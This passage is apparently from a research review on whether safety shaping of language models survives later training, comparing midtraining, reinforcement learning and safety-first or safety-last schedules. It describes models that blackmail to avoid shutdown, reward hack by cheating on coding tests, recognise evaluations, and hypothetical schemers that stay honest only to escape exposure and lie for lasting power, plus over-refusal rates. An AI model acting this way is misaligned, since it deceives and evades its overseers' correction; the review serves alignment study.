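OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, added that stage. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One trained on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs, about 340 million tokens, another on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and the third skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would neither hide nor amplify the effect of the documents.

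The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice's multiple-choice questions. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The seven chat tests covered behavior such as deceiving users and complying with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The two models trained on documents about AIs scored about the same on five of them. The one whose documents described well-behaved AIs did better on a blackmail scenario, while the other, whose documents described badly behaved AIs, did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs involving human well-being. The agent tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly.

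Reinforcement learning may not have erased the shaping, because the documents may never have had much effect on behavior so unlike the scenarios they described. The clearest effect that training could have erased was on the multiple-choice questions, and a gap remained there after reinforcement learning that had no safety reward.

Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, which is also a problem for a simple version of the claim. If unrewarded tendencies had no protection, we would expect them to fade or drift, but these mostly improved together. All of these tests prompted the model to reason first, so perhaps a model with more practice at reasoning is better at working out what a good answer requires. It may also be better at noticing that it is being tested. OpenAI raises a similar worry about the documents, which might make a model more aware of tests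 without making it better behaved.

Practice at following instructions may have made Olmo 3 safer, but it is a less likely explanation here because OpenAI's training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

OpenAI guesses that reading documents about AI misbehavior of any kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, so that it picks up good tendencies faster during reinforcement learning. This would explain why both models trained on documents matched or beat the third on every chat test. These results don't show that the models learned to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI describes them as in effect "helpful-only" models, meaning models trained to help but not to refuse.

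### Constitution documents followed by harmlessness training

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result from Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their documents were about Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Some resembled blog posts or podcast transcripts discussing the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that act in line with it.

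In the main test, the model works as an agent at a fictional company, learns that someone plans to shut it down and can prevent this by blackmail. Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the material specifically targeted such scenarios. The rate kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to about 350 million tokens.

To see whether the gain would last, they prepared four versions of a small model:

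- One trained only on general chat and agent data, mostly mathematics, coding and other harmless tasks.
- One trained on the constitution documents and then on the same general data.
- One trained on the documents and then on carefully written examples of harmless behavior.
- One trained on the documents and then on answers to questions about the model's values.

All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that targeted harmlessness. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account, reports that the versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout, both on the blackmail scenarios and similar temptations and on tests of how well the model followed the constitution and an automated audit of its general behavior. Kutasov and colleagues add that behavior kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in the version without documents.

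Anthropic chose harmlessness environments because they seemed most likely to reduce misbehavior. This gave the version without documents the best chance of catching up, so the experiment was a demanding test of whether the documents' early advantage was worth having. It was a much easier test of whether the shaping could last without reinforcement, because training rewarded related behavior throughout.

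It is less clear how closely related that behavior was. Until then, nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness environments had been conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts alone with access to email. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a small model, the rate of such misbehavior fell only slightly and soon leveled off, so rewarding harmlessness in conversation apparently taught the model little about blackmail. It may still have helped maintain what the model had learned from the documents, or the gain may have lasted because nothing in that training worked against it. Only a matching run on mathematics and code could tell these explanations apart.

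### Does the later reward explain the disagreement?

The most important difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic experiments is what the model was rewarded for after training on the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, and the effect of the documents was hard to find outside questions that resembled them. Anthropic's rewarded harmlessness, and the effect held up on tests that did not resemble the documents. The claim about continued reinforcement predicts this pattern, but several other differences between the experiments could also explain it.

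| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | About the size of o4-mini | Small ("Haiku-class") Claude model |
| Documents | Scenarios in which an AI makes a good or bad choice | Discussions of a constitution, plus stories |
| Quantity | About 340 million tokens | Over 300 million tokens in the largest set |
| Supervised stage before reinforcement learning | Reasoning data without safety training | General data with a little on harmlessness, or data on harmlessness or the model's values |
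| Behavior rewarded in reinforcement learning | Correct answers | Harmlessness |
| Main tests | Multiple-choice questions, chat and agent tests | Temptations such as blackmail, constitution tests, automated audit |

The quantity of text is the least likely explanation, since the two companies used similar amounts. The kind of document could easily matter. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds and got the best results from text that either resembled ordinary web pages or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way. Their stories also give a character's reasons for acting well, and in other experiments they found that examples with good reasoning worked much better than examples of good behavior alone.

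Google DeepMind had similar trouble in June 2026, when its interpretability team adapted a related method, Model Spec Midtraining, to Gemini 3 Flash. The team spent weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions of the model could list the traits that the documents described but did not reliably show them in conversation. Midtraining helped on most of the alignment tests after the team improved the documents and started from a pretrained model instead of one that could already chat. The team describes no reinforcement learning stage, so its work doesn't directly test whether the effects of midtraining survive one. It does suggest that a null result with one set of documents is weak evidence about midtraining in general.

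The model matters too. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a new token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs misbehave only when that token marks the context. The misbehavior was split equally among giving dangerous advice, acting against people's interests (by deceiving them, for example) and helping malicious users. They next trained the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the token, then fine-tuned it on harmful medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the instructions. In tests without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had not trained on the documents.

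The token's meaning lasted through a long stage of training that did not use the token. The method also worked to some extent with reinforcement learning, but the results did not carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Since results varied even within one family, it is not surprising that an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model differ.

Differences between the tests may explain more of the disagreement than differences between the models. Both companies used a version of the same blackmail scenario, and their results on it are closer than the headlines suggest. OpenAI's model trained on documents showing good behavior did substantially better on it than the model trained without them, even after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. This is a single scenario with one run per condition, but it counts against the strong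 claim that shaping has no lasting effect once the reward stops.

### Rules that later training used and rules it left out

Comparing two behaviors inside one model avoids most of these problems, because the model, the documents and the later training are all the same. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, did this with an invented programming language, "Python 4", which has rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They trained models on documents about the language and then fine-tuned them on up to 1,024 examples, most of them correct programs. The programs used four of the language's rules and left out another four that the documents had also taught. The table shows how often the models followed each group of rules in test problems designed to call for them, before and after fine-tuning on all the examples:

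| Model | Tokens about Python 4 | Rules that the examples used | Rules that the examples left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 22 million | 16% → 83% | 48% → 9% |
| Gemma, 31 billion parameters | 56 million | 39% → 88% | 60% → 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion parameters | 200 million | 76% → 91% | 75% → 50% |

The GLM result is the clearest because the model followed both groups of rules about equally often before fine-tuning. Afterward, the gap between the two groups was 41 points.

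The first group rose because the examples taught those rules from scratch, not because they preserved what the documents had taught. A GLM model without any Python 4 documents also reached 77% on those rules. The second group may have fallen because imitating text also teaches a model to avoid what the text leaves out, as with Luo and colleagues' deleted grammar expansions, rather than because of neglect. Baines and colleagues also did not swap the two groups of rules, so some of the gap could come from differences between the rules.

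Reinforcement learning gave a milder result. The researchers briefly fine-tuned a Gemma model on examples, then rewarded it for working programs. The model came to follow the rules used in the examples in more than 70% of cases. Its use of the other rules did not decline, but it leveled off at around 20%, and the model usually solved problems that called for those rules in some other way. The model had rarely followed any of the rules at the start, so this run shows more about how slowly unrewarded rules develop than about how well they last.

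The main experiment used an invented shipping business in which the model assigns crews to trading runs. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All then trained on 8,192 examples in which both policies lead to the same choice. In tests where the policies conflict, the GLM model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a model trained on neither set of documents. The shaping therefore lasted through supervised training that favored neither policy.

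It was easy to reverse, though. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the cheapest crew was the right answer and the charter's choice was wrong, the same model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still explain and endorse the charter about as well as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

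Neutral reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. The researchers rewarded a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on tasks in which both policies earn the same score. With supervised examples, the charter documents raised charter-following by a reported 34%. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the increase was only 8%, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew whichever documents they had read. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the documents' effect shrank only slightly, though that run was shorter.

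Geodesic's toy model offers a possible reason. Among equally rewarded behaviors, reinforcement learning tends to favor whichever is already more common, and before reinforcement learning the model with charter documents chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's choice (32% against 26%). If this explanation is right, neutral reinforcement learning can either protect or erase a shaped behavior, depending on whether the shaping made it more common than the alternatives. It would be worth testing this with more charter documents.

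Shaping can even make matters worse when the later reward favors something harmful. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the test, and models that learn to do this sometimes start behaving badly in general. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this broader misbehavior by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200 million tokens of documents that present reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model adopted that view and defended it when challenged. The researchers then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems.

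On a combined scale of misbehavior from 0 to 1, the runs with documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and those without ended between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents' effect thus lasted through reinforcement learning, but it was the opposite of the intended one. Jose and Stastny suspect that documents are good at creating new associations but bad at overriding existing ones, such as a link between cheating and being a bad character. An instruction that permitted the cheating during training did prevent the wider misbehavior.

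### An experiment that would settle the question

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran half of the experiment that the question needs. OpenAI compared models with and without shaping when nothing deliberately rewarded good behavior afterward, and Anthropic compared them when something did. A full version would train four groups of models that start from the same pretrained weights:

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning that also rewards the shaped behavior |
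|---|---|---|
| Neutral documents first | Group A | Group C |
| Documents about the behavior first | Group B | Group D |

Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, models misbehave 60% of the time with neutral documents and 20% with documents about good behavior. These invented figures show how the results might look afterward:

| Group | If shaping needs continued reward | If shaping lasts by itself |
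|---|---|---|
| A: neither | 60% | 60% |
| B: shaping only | 55% | 22% |
| C: reward only | 40% | 40% |
| D: both | 15% | 15% |

In the first case, the documents account for a difference of 5 points without later reward (60 − 55) and 25 points with it (40 − 15). In the second, they account for 38 points without later reward. Group B's result distinguishes the two cases, but Anthropic's experiment had no equivalent group. OpenAI's did, but its documents had little clear effect on most of the chat and agent tests.

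The comparison between C and D could mislead. If the reward is strong enough to teach the behavior to any model, both groups will end up at 15%, and the documents' effect will seem to have faded when the reward has made the documents unnecessary. This happened in the shipping experiment. When every example followed the charter, GLM models ended up following it 98% of the time with or without charter documents. So it is important to compare each group with its own starting point as well as with the others.

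*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, compares two models trained with the same computing power. One was trained on a standard reinforcement learning mixture. The other was trained on the same mixture, but with 5% replaced by conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Even when the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health.

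This suggests that a small share of reward is enough for groups C and D. It also means that the reward could spread to behaviors the experimenters meant to leave unrewarded. So a second shaped behavior in the same model, as in the Python 4 test, would be a clean comparison only if it were very different from the first.

Groups A and B need a neutral reward. Mathematics and code with automatic checking are probably the best choice, because a language model that grades chat answers may reward good behavior without anyone intending it. Group A would measure any remaining effect, such as the rise in OpenAI's chat scores. Researchers should test only behaviors that the documents had visibly changed before reinforcement learning began, and should repeat the tests at several points during it to distinguish behaviors that faded from those that never spread.

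Finally, each group needs several runs. Most of Baines and colleagues' results come from a single run per condition. Jose and Stastny ran four or five, and the runs within one of their conditions differed by up to 0.18 on their scale, about as large as many of the effects at issue. Five runs in each of four groups makes 20, and repeating the experiment with a second model and a second kind of document would bring the total to 80. That many runs would be practical with small models, but O'Brien and colleagues' results at different model sizes give reason to doubt that the answer would hold for large ones.

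## Should safety training come before, after or during capability training?

A developer with a model to train now can't wait for 80 experimental runs, and has to choose an order for safety training and capability training (training that makes a model better at tasks such as mathematics or coding) on the evidence there is. There are four main schedules:

- Safety first: train the model to behave safely, then train only its abilities.
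- Safety last: train its abilities, then train it to behave safely.
- Mixed throughout: include a small share of safety training at every stage.
- Early and then maintained: shape the model's behavior before most of its abilities develop, then go on rewarding that behavior in a small share of later training.

If a behavior loses its protection when the reward stops, the schedules should differ most partway through training. Take the refusal score from the chatbot example, in which each safety update raises the score by 0.1 times the chance that the model complies. Suppose the model starts out refusing half of harmful requests, and each step of capability training lowers the score by 0.00005. The developer has 100,000 steps and can spend 1,000 of them on safety. Under the last schedule, the developer uses 100 of these at the start and spreads the other 900 over the rest of the run. The table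 gives the share of harmful requests that the model refuses:

| Schedule | After 1,000 steps | After 50,000 steps | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 99% | 89% | 41% |
| Safety last | 49% | 8% | 99% |
| Mixed throughout | 60% | 94% | 95% |
| Early and then maintained | 90% | 94% | 94% |

A developer who tested only the finished model would put safety training last, even though that model spent most of its training complying with nearly every request. The invented figures also assume capability training steadily damages safe behavior. If it did no damage, a model given safety training first would stay at 99%, and that order would be the cheapest choice.

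### Safety first

Doing safety training before capability training is the simplest form of one-time shaping. The developer needs safety data for only one stage and doesn't have to build safety graders for later ones. However, capability training could then weaken the safety behavior without anyone noticing.

In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried both orders on a Llama 3 model that could follow instructions but gave harmful answers to more than half of openly harmful requests. Each stage used direct preference optimization, the method in Plaut's experiment, on 10,000 examples. A safety classifier judged whether responses were harmless, and a language model judged helpfulness on a scale where the starting model scores 50%.

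| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 66.5% | 62.3% or 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 75.1% | 62.4% |

The model was safer when safety training came second. It is unclear whether it was also less helpful, because the paper gives a helpfulness score of 72.3% when safety training came first in one place and an average that implies 62.3% in another.

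By Plaut's measure of persistence, 54% of the safety gain survived helpfulness training, compared with 84% in Plaut's experiment. Helpfulness survived safety training much better than in Plaut's experiment (64%, against about 10%), so safety does not always persist better than helpfulness. The tests may explain part of the difference, since refusing conflicts with helpfulness more directly than the caution of Plaut's agents did.

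When Lin and colleagues added a third training stage, on truthfulness, the harmless rate fell further, to 52.7%, only six percentage points above the model's starting rate.

They then protected the safety training without rewarding it again. After the first stage, their method, which is related to gradient projection, ranks the directions in the safety update by how much they affect the model's output and confines later updates to the least important ones. It uses a sample of safety examples to decide how many directions later updates can use, and by default keeps at least two-thirds of the original safety reward. With this restriction, the harmless rate was 88.1% when safety came first and 92.7% when it came last. It was still 87.3% after the third stage.

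Giving later training more room had little benefit. In a test with different helpfulness data, widening the space allowed for updates from 12 directions to 26 lowered the harmless rate from 93.8% to 81.3%, while helpfulness stayed roughly level beyond 14 directions. Training safety first can therefore work without further reward if later updates avoid the weights that matter for safety, as the overlap view predicts. Like gradient projection, this approach requires keeping some safety examples.

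### Good goals before situational awareness

Some alignment researchers favor shaping a model early for a reason unrelated to forgetting. A model might develop situational awareness, meaning it knows what it is and that it is in training, while it has goals its developers would reject. It could then work out that bad behavior would lead to training that changes those goals, and so behave well until training ends. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

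Safety training that comes after capability training changes the model very little. The model already gives the right answers, so the safety loss and its gradient are close to zero. If the model has good goals first, the knowledge it gains from capability training does less harm and may even help it protect those goals, as Ruthenis argues.

The researchers turn this into a set of rules for developers:

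- If the model has situational awareness but no clear goals, start again.
- If it has bad goals or shows early signs of deception, start again.
- If its abilities are about to jump and its goals are not yet good, start again.
- If it has good goals but no situational awareness, train it to have that awareness.

The rules depend on knowing a model's goals, which nobody can yet read reliably. Following the rules could also be very expensive, because starting again might mean repeating months of pretraining. The researchers who proposed the plan acknowledge both problems. They add that deceptive models may far outnumber models with good goals, in which case a developer might restart many times without getting a model with good goals.

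One objection to training for safety first is that a model can't have the goal of helping human beings flourish before it knows what a human being is. At best it has a rough stand-in for that goal, and what matters is how the stand-in develops as the model learns more. Another objection is that preserving goals may not be the hard part. A model trained to please its users might keep the same goal after a jump in ability and find ways of pleasing them that nobody wanted. Defenders reply that a model that really wants to help people would ask them what they meant when its goals became unclear.

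Both objections seem partly right, but they are stronger arguments against stopping safety training early than against starting it early. If a model's understanding of its goals keeps changing, someone has to keep correcting that understanding.

The order is difficult to follow with present language models. Web text contains many descriptions of how companies train chatbots, so a model can learn a good deal about its situation during pretraining, before any ordinary safety training. Developers who want to follow the order would have to filter the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did for one of their models, or include safety data in pretraining.

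### Safety last

Safety training at the end can repair damage from earlier stages, and no later stage can undo the repair before release. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, this order produced the safer model. The repair can also require little data. Yong and Bach found that fifty safety examples were enough to restore refusals in one reasoning model.

Safety training after capability training usually makes a model less capable. *ThinkSafe* (2026) calls this a "safety tax", a term from earlier work for the loss of reasoning ability when a reasoning model's safety is restored. The size of the loss seems to depend on the method. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning gave reasoning models unstable safety gains and made them worse at reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning across several families of models.

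*ThinkSafe* avoids the problem differently. It steers a model toward refusing and uses the reasoning the model writes as training data. On a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, this produced a safer model than reinforcement learning did, with comparable reasoning and much less computing time. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training on answers close to a model's own causes less forgetting.

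Safety training that comes after capability training may also be shallow. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models separate safe from unsafe content better in their final answers than in the reasoning that leads to them. Rewarding only the final answer can leave the unsafe reasoning in place. The paper proposes rewarding the reasoning as well, and starting half of the training examples with reasoning that has already gone wrong, so that the model has to recover from it.

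The more serious weakness of leaving safety training until last is the long period before it starts. During that time, the model learns to write code, use tools and make plans, but no training shapes what it does with those skills. It may also learn to reward hack, and wider misbehavior can follow. By the time safety training starts, the model may already have the situational awareness that the argument above warns about, and a good score at the end can't show whether the training came too late.

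### Capability first, then both together

Shanghai AI Lab used a variation of the safety-last order for *SafeWork-R1* (2025). The lab taught Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles both images and text, to write out long chains of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewarded only general ability, and the second rewarded safety, good values and general ability together.

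The lab chose this order after noticing that a model's safety tended to decline with later training on complex tasks. Because safety tasks are often simpler than long reasoning problems, the lab also wanted to establish the harder skills first and keep the easier training from overwriting them. Finally, it expected a more capable model to understand complicated requests better and therefore respond to them more safely.

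Compared with the original model, which had neither kind of reinforcement learning, the finished model scored on average 46.5% higher on safety benchmarks and 13.5% higher on seven general ones. These results show no sign of a safety tax, but a model trained for the same length of time on ability alone might have gained more than 13.5%. The scores also don't show that another order would have done worse. The lab's observation about forgetting motivated the design and is consistent with the claim about reinforcement, but it is not a controlled result.

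The last stage of the schedule, meant to shorten the model's reasoning, still reinforced safety and values, using data with their own rewards. The lab had noticed that the model's reasoning was less safe than its final answers, and hoped that shorter reasoning would leave less room for unsafe content.

### Mixed throughout

If every stage includes safety training, the model keeps being rewarded for refusing when it should. According to the claim, its refusals should then survive, provided the safety data are plentiful and varied enough. This schedule also needs a grader that stays reliable for the whole run.

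Continued reward maintains whatever behavior the grader favors, including behavior it favors by mistake, and good graders take work to build. For the second stage of SafeWork-R1's reinforcement learning, Shanghai AI Lab trained a grader on about 45,000 safety examples with images, plus 20,000 ordinary requests so that it would not favor needless refusals. On the lab's own test set, it agreed with human labels 85.7% of the time. This was better than any other model tested, including GPT-4.1 at 77.9%, but the grader was still wrong on about one difficult case in seven.

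A developer can also keep safety in the training signal without a grader. *Selective Generalization* lists seven methods for improving a model's abilities while maintaining its alignment. A developer can mix alignment data with capability data, use gradient projection, or penalize changes in the model's responses to alignment prompts or in its internal representation of them. These methods all need alignment examples during capability training. Safe LoRA, also on the list, instead uses the difference between the model's weights before and after its original safety training.

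The most extensive test of mixing is OpenAI's June 2026 study, in which Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with conversations in which the model was rewarded for good traits. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, and 30 of those gains were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Three of the declines were also significant.

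The conversations covered 15 traits, such as openness to correction and care about irreversible harm, in 12 fields such as law and engineering. A language model wrote them so that neither simply helping nor refusing outright would be a good answer. In one, a warehouse manager wants to update the software on 620 robots within 50 minutes to make their lights look brighter for visitors. A good answer would be to skip the update or try it on a few robots that are charging.

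As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the good traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked, while the model rewarded for the good traits improved on seven. The gains therefore came from what the training rewarded rather than from the conversations alone.

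The downsides were modest. The model trained on good traits refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the model trained on the standard mixture. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2%, though refusing is often the right response there. It also scored higher on a set of graduate-level science questions (76.2% versus 71.5%) and on a benchmark of realistic software tasks (30.5% versus 23.4%).

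The model trained on good traits was also harder to push into bad behavior with a prompt. An instruction to give careless medical advice lowered its average score on five health tests from 0.455 to 0.336, while the standard model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Both models responded about equally to an instruction to be careful, so the training on good traits had not simply made the model harder to steer.

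Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice. This is a harsher test than neutral training on mathematics, because the new data directly reward the opposite of what the model has learned. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Model trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
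| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the first also began behaving badly in many areas unrelated to medicine, while the second mostly did not. However, the first model had been through no reinforcement learning at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long stage of reinforcement learning might make a model's general behavior harder to change, whether or not it rewards good traits. They had already trained a model on the standard mixture for their other comparisons, so they could easily test this by fine-tuning that model on the same bad advice.

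The study rewarded good traits in only one stage of training and did not test the model after a later stage of ordinary capability training without that reward. It is strong evidence that using a small share of reward for good traits can change behavior broadly, but weaker evidence about how long the change lasts once that reward ends.

### Early and then maintained

The fourth schedule has the advantages of early shaping without relying on it to last. It addresses the worry about situational awareness as far as any schedule can, and the later reward repairs what capability training damages. It also takes the most work, because the developer has to prepare data for pretraining or midtraining as well as for every later stage. A mistake in the early data is expensive to fix because the developer may have to retrain the model from the beginning.

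Starting too early might also be a mistake. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens each. Three versions received safety data, beginning at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%, and saw only harmless text until then. The fourth trained on harmless text throughout.

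There were three kinds of safety data. The first was harmful passages that another model had rewritten to keep the facts but explain the danger. The second was conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons. The third, used for only some versions of the models, was harmful passages with a warning tag inserted at random points, so that the models would learn to associate the tag with harmful text. The tags allowed a cautious way of generating answers, called SafeBeam, which writes ten candidates at once and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

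With ordinary generation, models whose safety data began after 20% or 60% of the tokens were the safest right after pretraining. The model trained only on harmless text was the least safe, presumably because it never learned how to respond to harm. The models ranked similarly after standard instruction training, which included some safety examples.

Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for one pass over a set of grade-school math problems with no safety content. Under ordinary generation, the model whose safety data began after 20% of pretraining resisted harmful requests best. With SafeBeam, the model trained on safety data from the start did best. That makes sense if SafeBeam depends on a strong link between the tag and harmful text, since that model had the most training on the link.

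Starting safety training early did not clearly reduce ability. Average accuracy on seven general tests was 37.2% with safety data from the start, 36.7% when it was added 20% of the way through training, 35.6% when it was added 60% of the way through, and 36.1% without it. Models given safety data earlier were also slightly more likely to answer harmless requests under ordinary generation.

These results are weaker evidence about one-time shaping than they seem, because the safety data, once introduced, continued until the end of pretraining. Models that started earlier therefore also saw more of them, with safety data in the mixture for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens respectively. Sam and colleagues rightly point out that more safety data did not always make a model safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But quantity and timing could both matter. Starting at 20% might do best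 because it combines a large amount of safety data with some general knowledge to build on.

A better test of timing would give every model the same amount of safety data, say 120 billion tokens, either in a block at the beginning, middle or end of pretraining, or spread evenly throughout. All the models would then get the same mathematics training. If the early block did as well as the even spread, the shaping would have lasted without further reward. The mathematics stage should also be much longer than one pass through a small dataset.

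Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data may work better once a model knows something about language and the world, and that before then it may teach only shallow rules. A similar objection about goals is that a model can't want to help people before it knows what people are. If both are right, the best time to start safety training is early, but not at the very beginning. One experiment on one small model is weak evidence for this, and the best starting point for a large model could be quite different.

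### The evidence for each schedule

None of these experiments compares all four schedules on the same model. Early shaping with later maintenance is probably the safest default, because it does reasonably well whether or not shaping lasts by itself. But the evidence for it is indirect, and a developer who can run only one safety stage has better evidence for putting it near the end.

| Schedule | Evidence in favor | Evidence against, or missing |
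|---|---|---|
| Safety first | Plaut's agents kept 84% of their safety gain. With restricted later updates, the model of Lin and colleagues was still harmless 87% of the time after two more stages. | Without the restriction, the same model's harmless rate fell from 90% to 53%. Reasoning training often removes most refusals. |
| Safety last | It gave the safer model in the plain version of the test by Lin and colleagues. A few dozen examples can restore refusals. | Unsafe reasoning may remain behind safe answers. The model gains its abilities before anyone shapes its behavior. |
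| Capability first, then both together (a variant of safety last) | Shanghai AI Lab improved safety and general ability in one model. | The results include no comparison with another order. |
| Mixed throughout | A 5% share of reward for good traits improved 44 of 53 tests in the study by Jagadeesh and colleagues. | Three tests got significantly worse. The model used for comparison in the harmful fine-tuning test had no reinforcement learning. |
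| Early and then maintained | Safety data from the 20% point of pretraining held up best after mathematics training, under ordinary generation, in the study by Sam and colleagues. Anthropic's models kept the lead they gained from constitution documents when later training rewarded harmlessness. | Models that started earlier also saw more safety data. Neither study stopped the safety training early to see whether its effect would last. |

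## Can continued reward preserve a behavior while changing the motive behind it?

A developer who rewards honest answers at every stage can reasonably expect the finished model to be honest on questions like those in training, but can infer much less from the reward about why the model is honest. A "caring model" might tell the truth because it cares about not misleading people, and a "grader-pleaser" because it expects a grader to check. A "schemer" might want something else entirely and be honest because that gets it through training and into use.

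Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers, not its reasons for giving them. If the three models give the same honest answers to every training question, they get the same scores, and more training of the same kind won't favor one motive over another. The same problem arose in a much simpler system, a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this example. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

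Motives become distinguishable only in situations where they lead to different behavior:

| Situation | Caring model | Grader-pleaser | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards honest answers | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| The grader mistakenly prefers a confident false answer | Honest | Lies | Probably lies |
| Developers openly offer a high reward for a harmful lie, to see which models take it | Honest | Lies | Honest, to avoid exposure |
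| Nobody is grading, and a lie would save effort | Honest | Hard to predict | Honest unless the lie serves its goal |
| A lie would give the model lasting power | Honest | Depends on whether the lie affects its score | Lies |

Ordinary training consists mostly of the situation in the top row. The open offer exposes a grader-pleaser, but a schemer that recognizes the test will pass it. The last situation would expose the schemer, but nobody wants to run that test for real, and a capable model may recognize a simulation.

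The rebuilding argument works only if the loss rises when a model loses a behavior. If a new mechanism gives the same answers for a different reason, the loss stays the same and training has nothing to correct. Continued reinforcement therefore protects honest behavior in the situations the grader covers, but it protects caring about honesty only if caring earns a better score there than the alternatives.

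Caring about what people want can lower a model's score. The grader that Shanghai AI Lab built for its safety stage disagreed with human labels on about one in seven difficult cases. On the difficult cases, a model that always gave the answer people wanted would score about 86%, while one that had learned to predict the grader's mistakes could score 100%.

### How training selects a motive

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, treats training as a process of selection. An internal pattern gains influence over a model's behavior if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. The post loosely defines a motive as a pattern that favors actions the model expects to lead to some result. This definition is meant for predicting choices and doesn't imply that the network has a separate part that wants things.

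The post identifies three kinds of motive that could earn the highest score under a flawed reward. A model could want reward itself, or something closely tied to it. It could have a long-term goal that it can pursue only if its developers release it, and so seek reward in order to be released. Or it could have a mix of narrow motives, such as passing the tests in coding tasks and flattering users in chat, that together earn the highest score. A model that wants what its developers intended will usually score a little lower, because it won't exploit the grader's mistakes.

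The middle case is deceptive alignment, which Højmark and colleagues trace to a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Reward can't remove the model's hidden goal because the goal never leads to a low-scoring answer. Reward may even strengthen the goal, since the goal produces the good behavior.

However, training does not necessarily produce the motive that scores best. It stops well before it has found every way to raise the score, and a model never learns a cheat that it never tries. The result therefore also depends on where the model starts and how widely a motive works, because training strengthens a motive in every kind of task where it helps.

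The first two factors have a simple formula. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows it from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. If a share *p* of a model's answers have some trait, the pressure on that trait depends on its covariance with reward:

p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

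Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and those answers earn an average reward of 0.8, while the rest average 0.5. The covariance between the trait and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027, so the trait becomes more common. If only 1% of answers had the trait, the covariance would be about 0.003 and the trait would spread about nine times more slowly. Under this formula, the trait can spread without causing the higher reward, just because it tends to occur in answers that do well. Similarly, in a selective sweep in cavefish, the DNA next to a helpful mutation spreads along with it.

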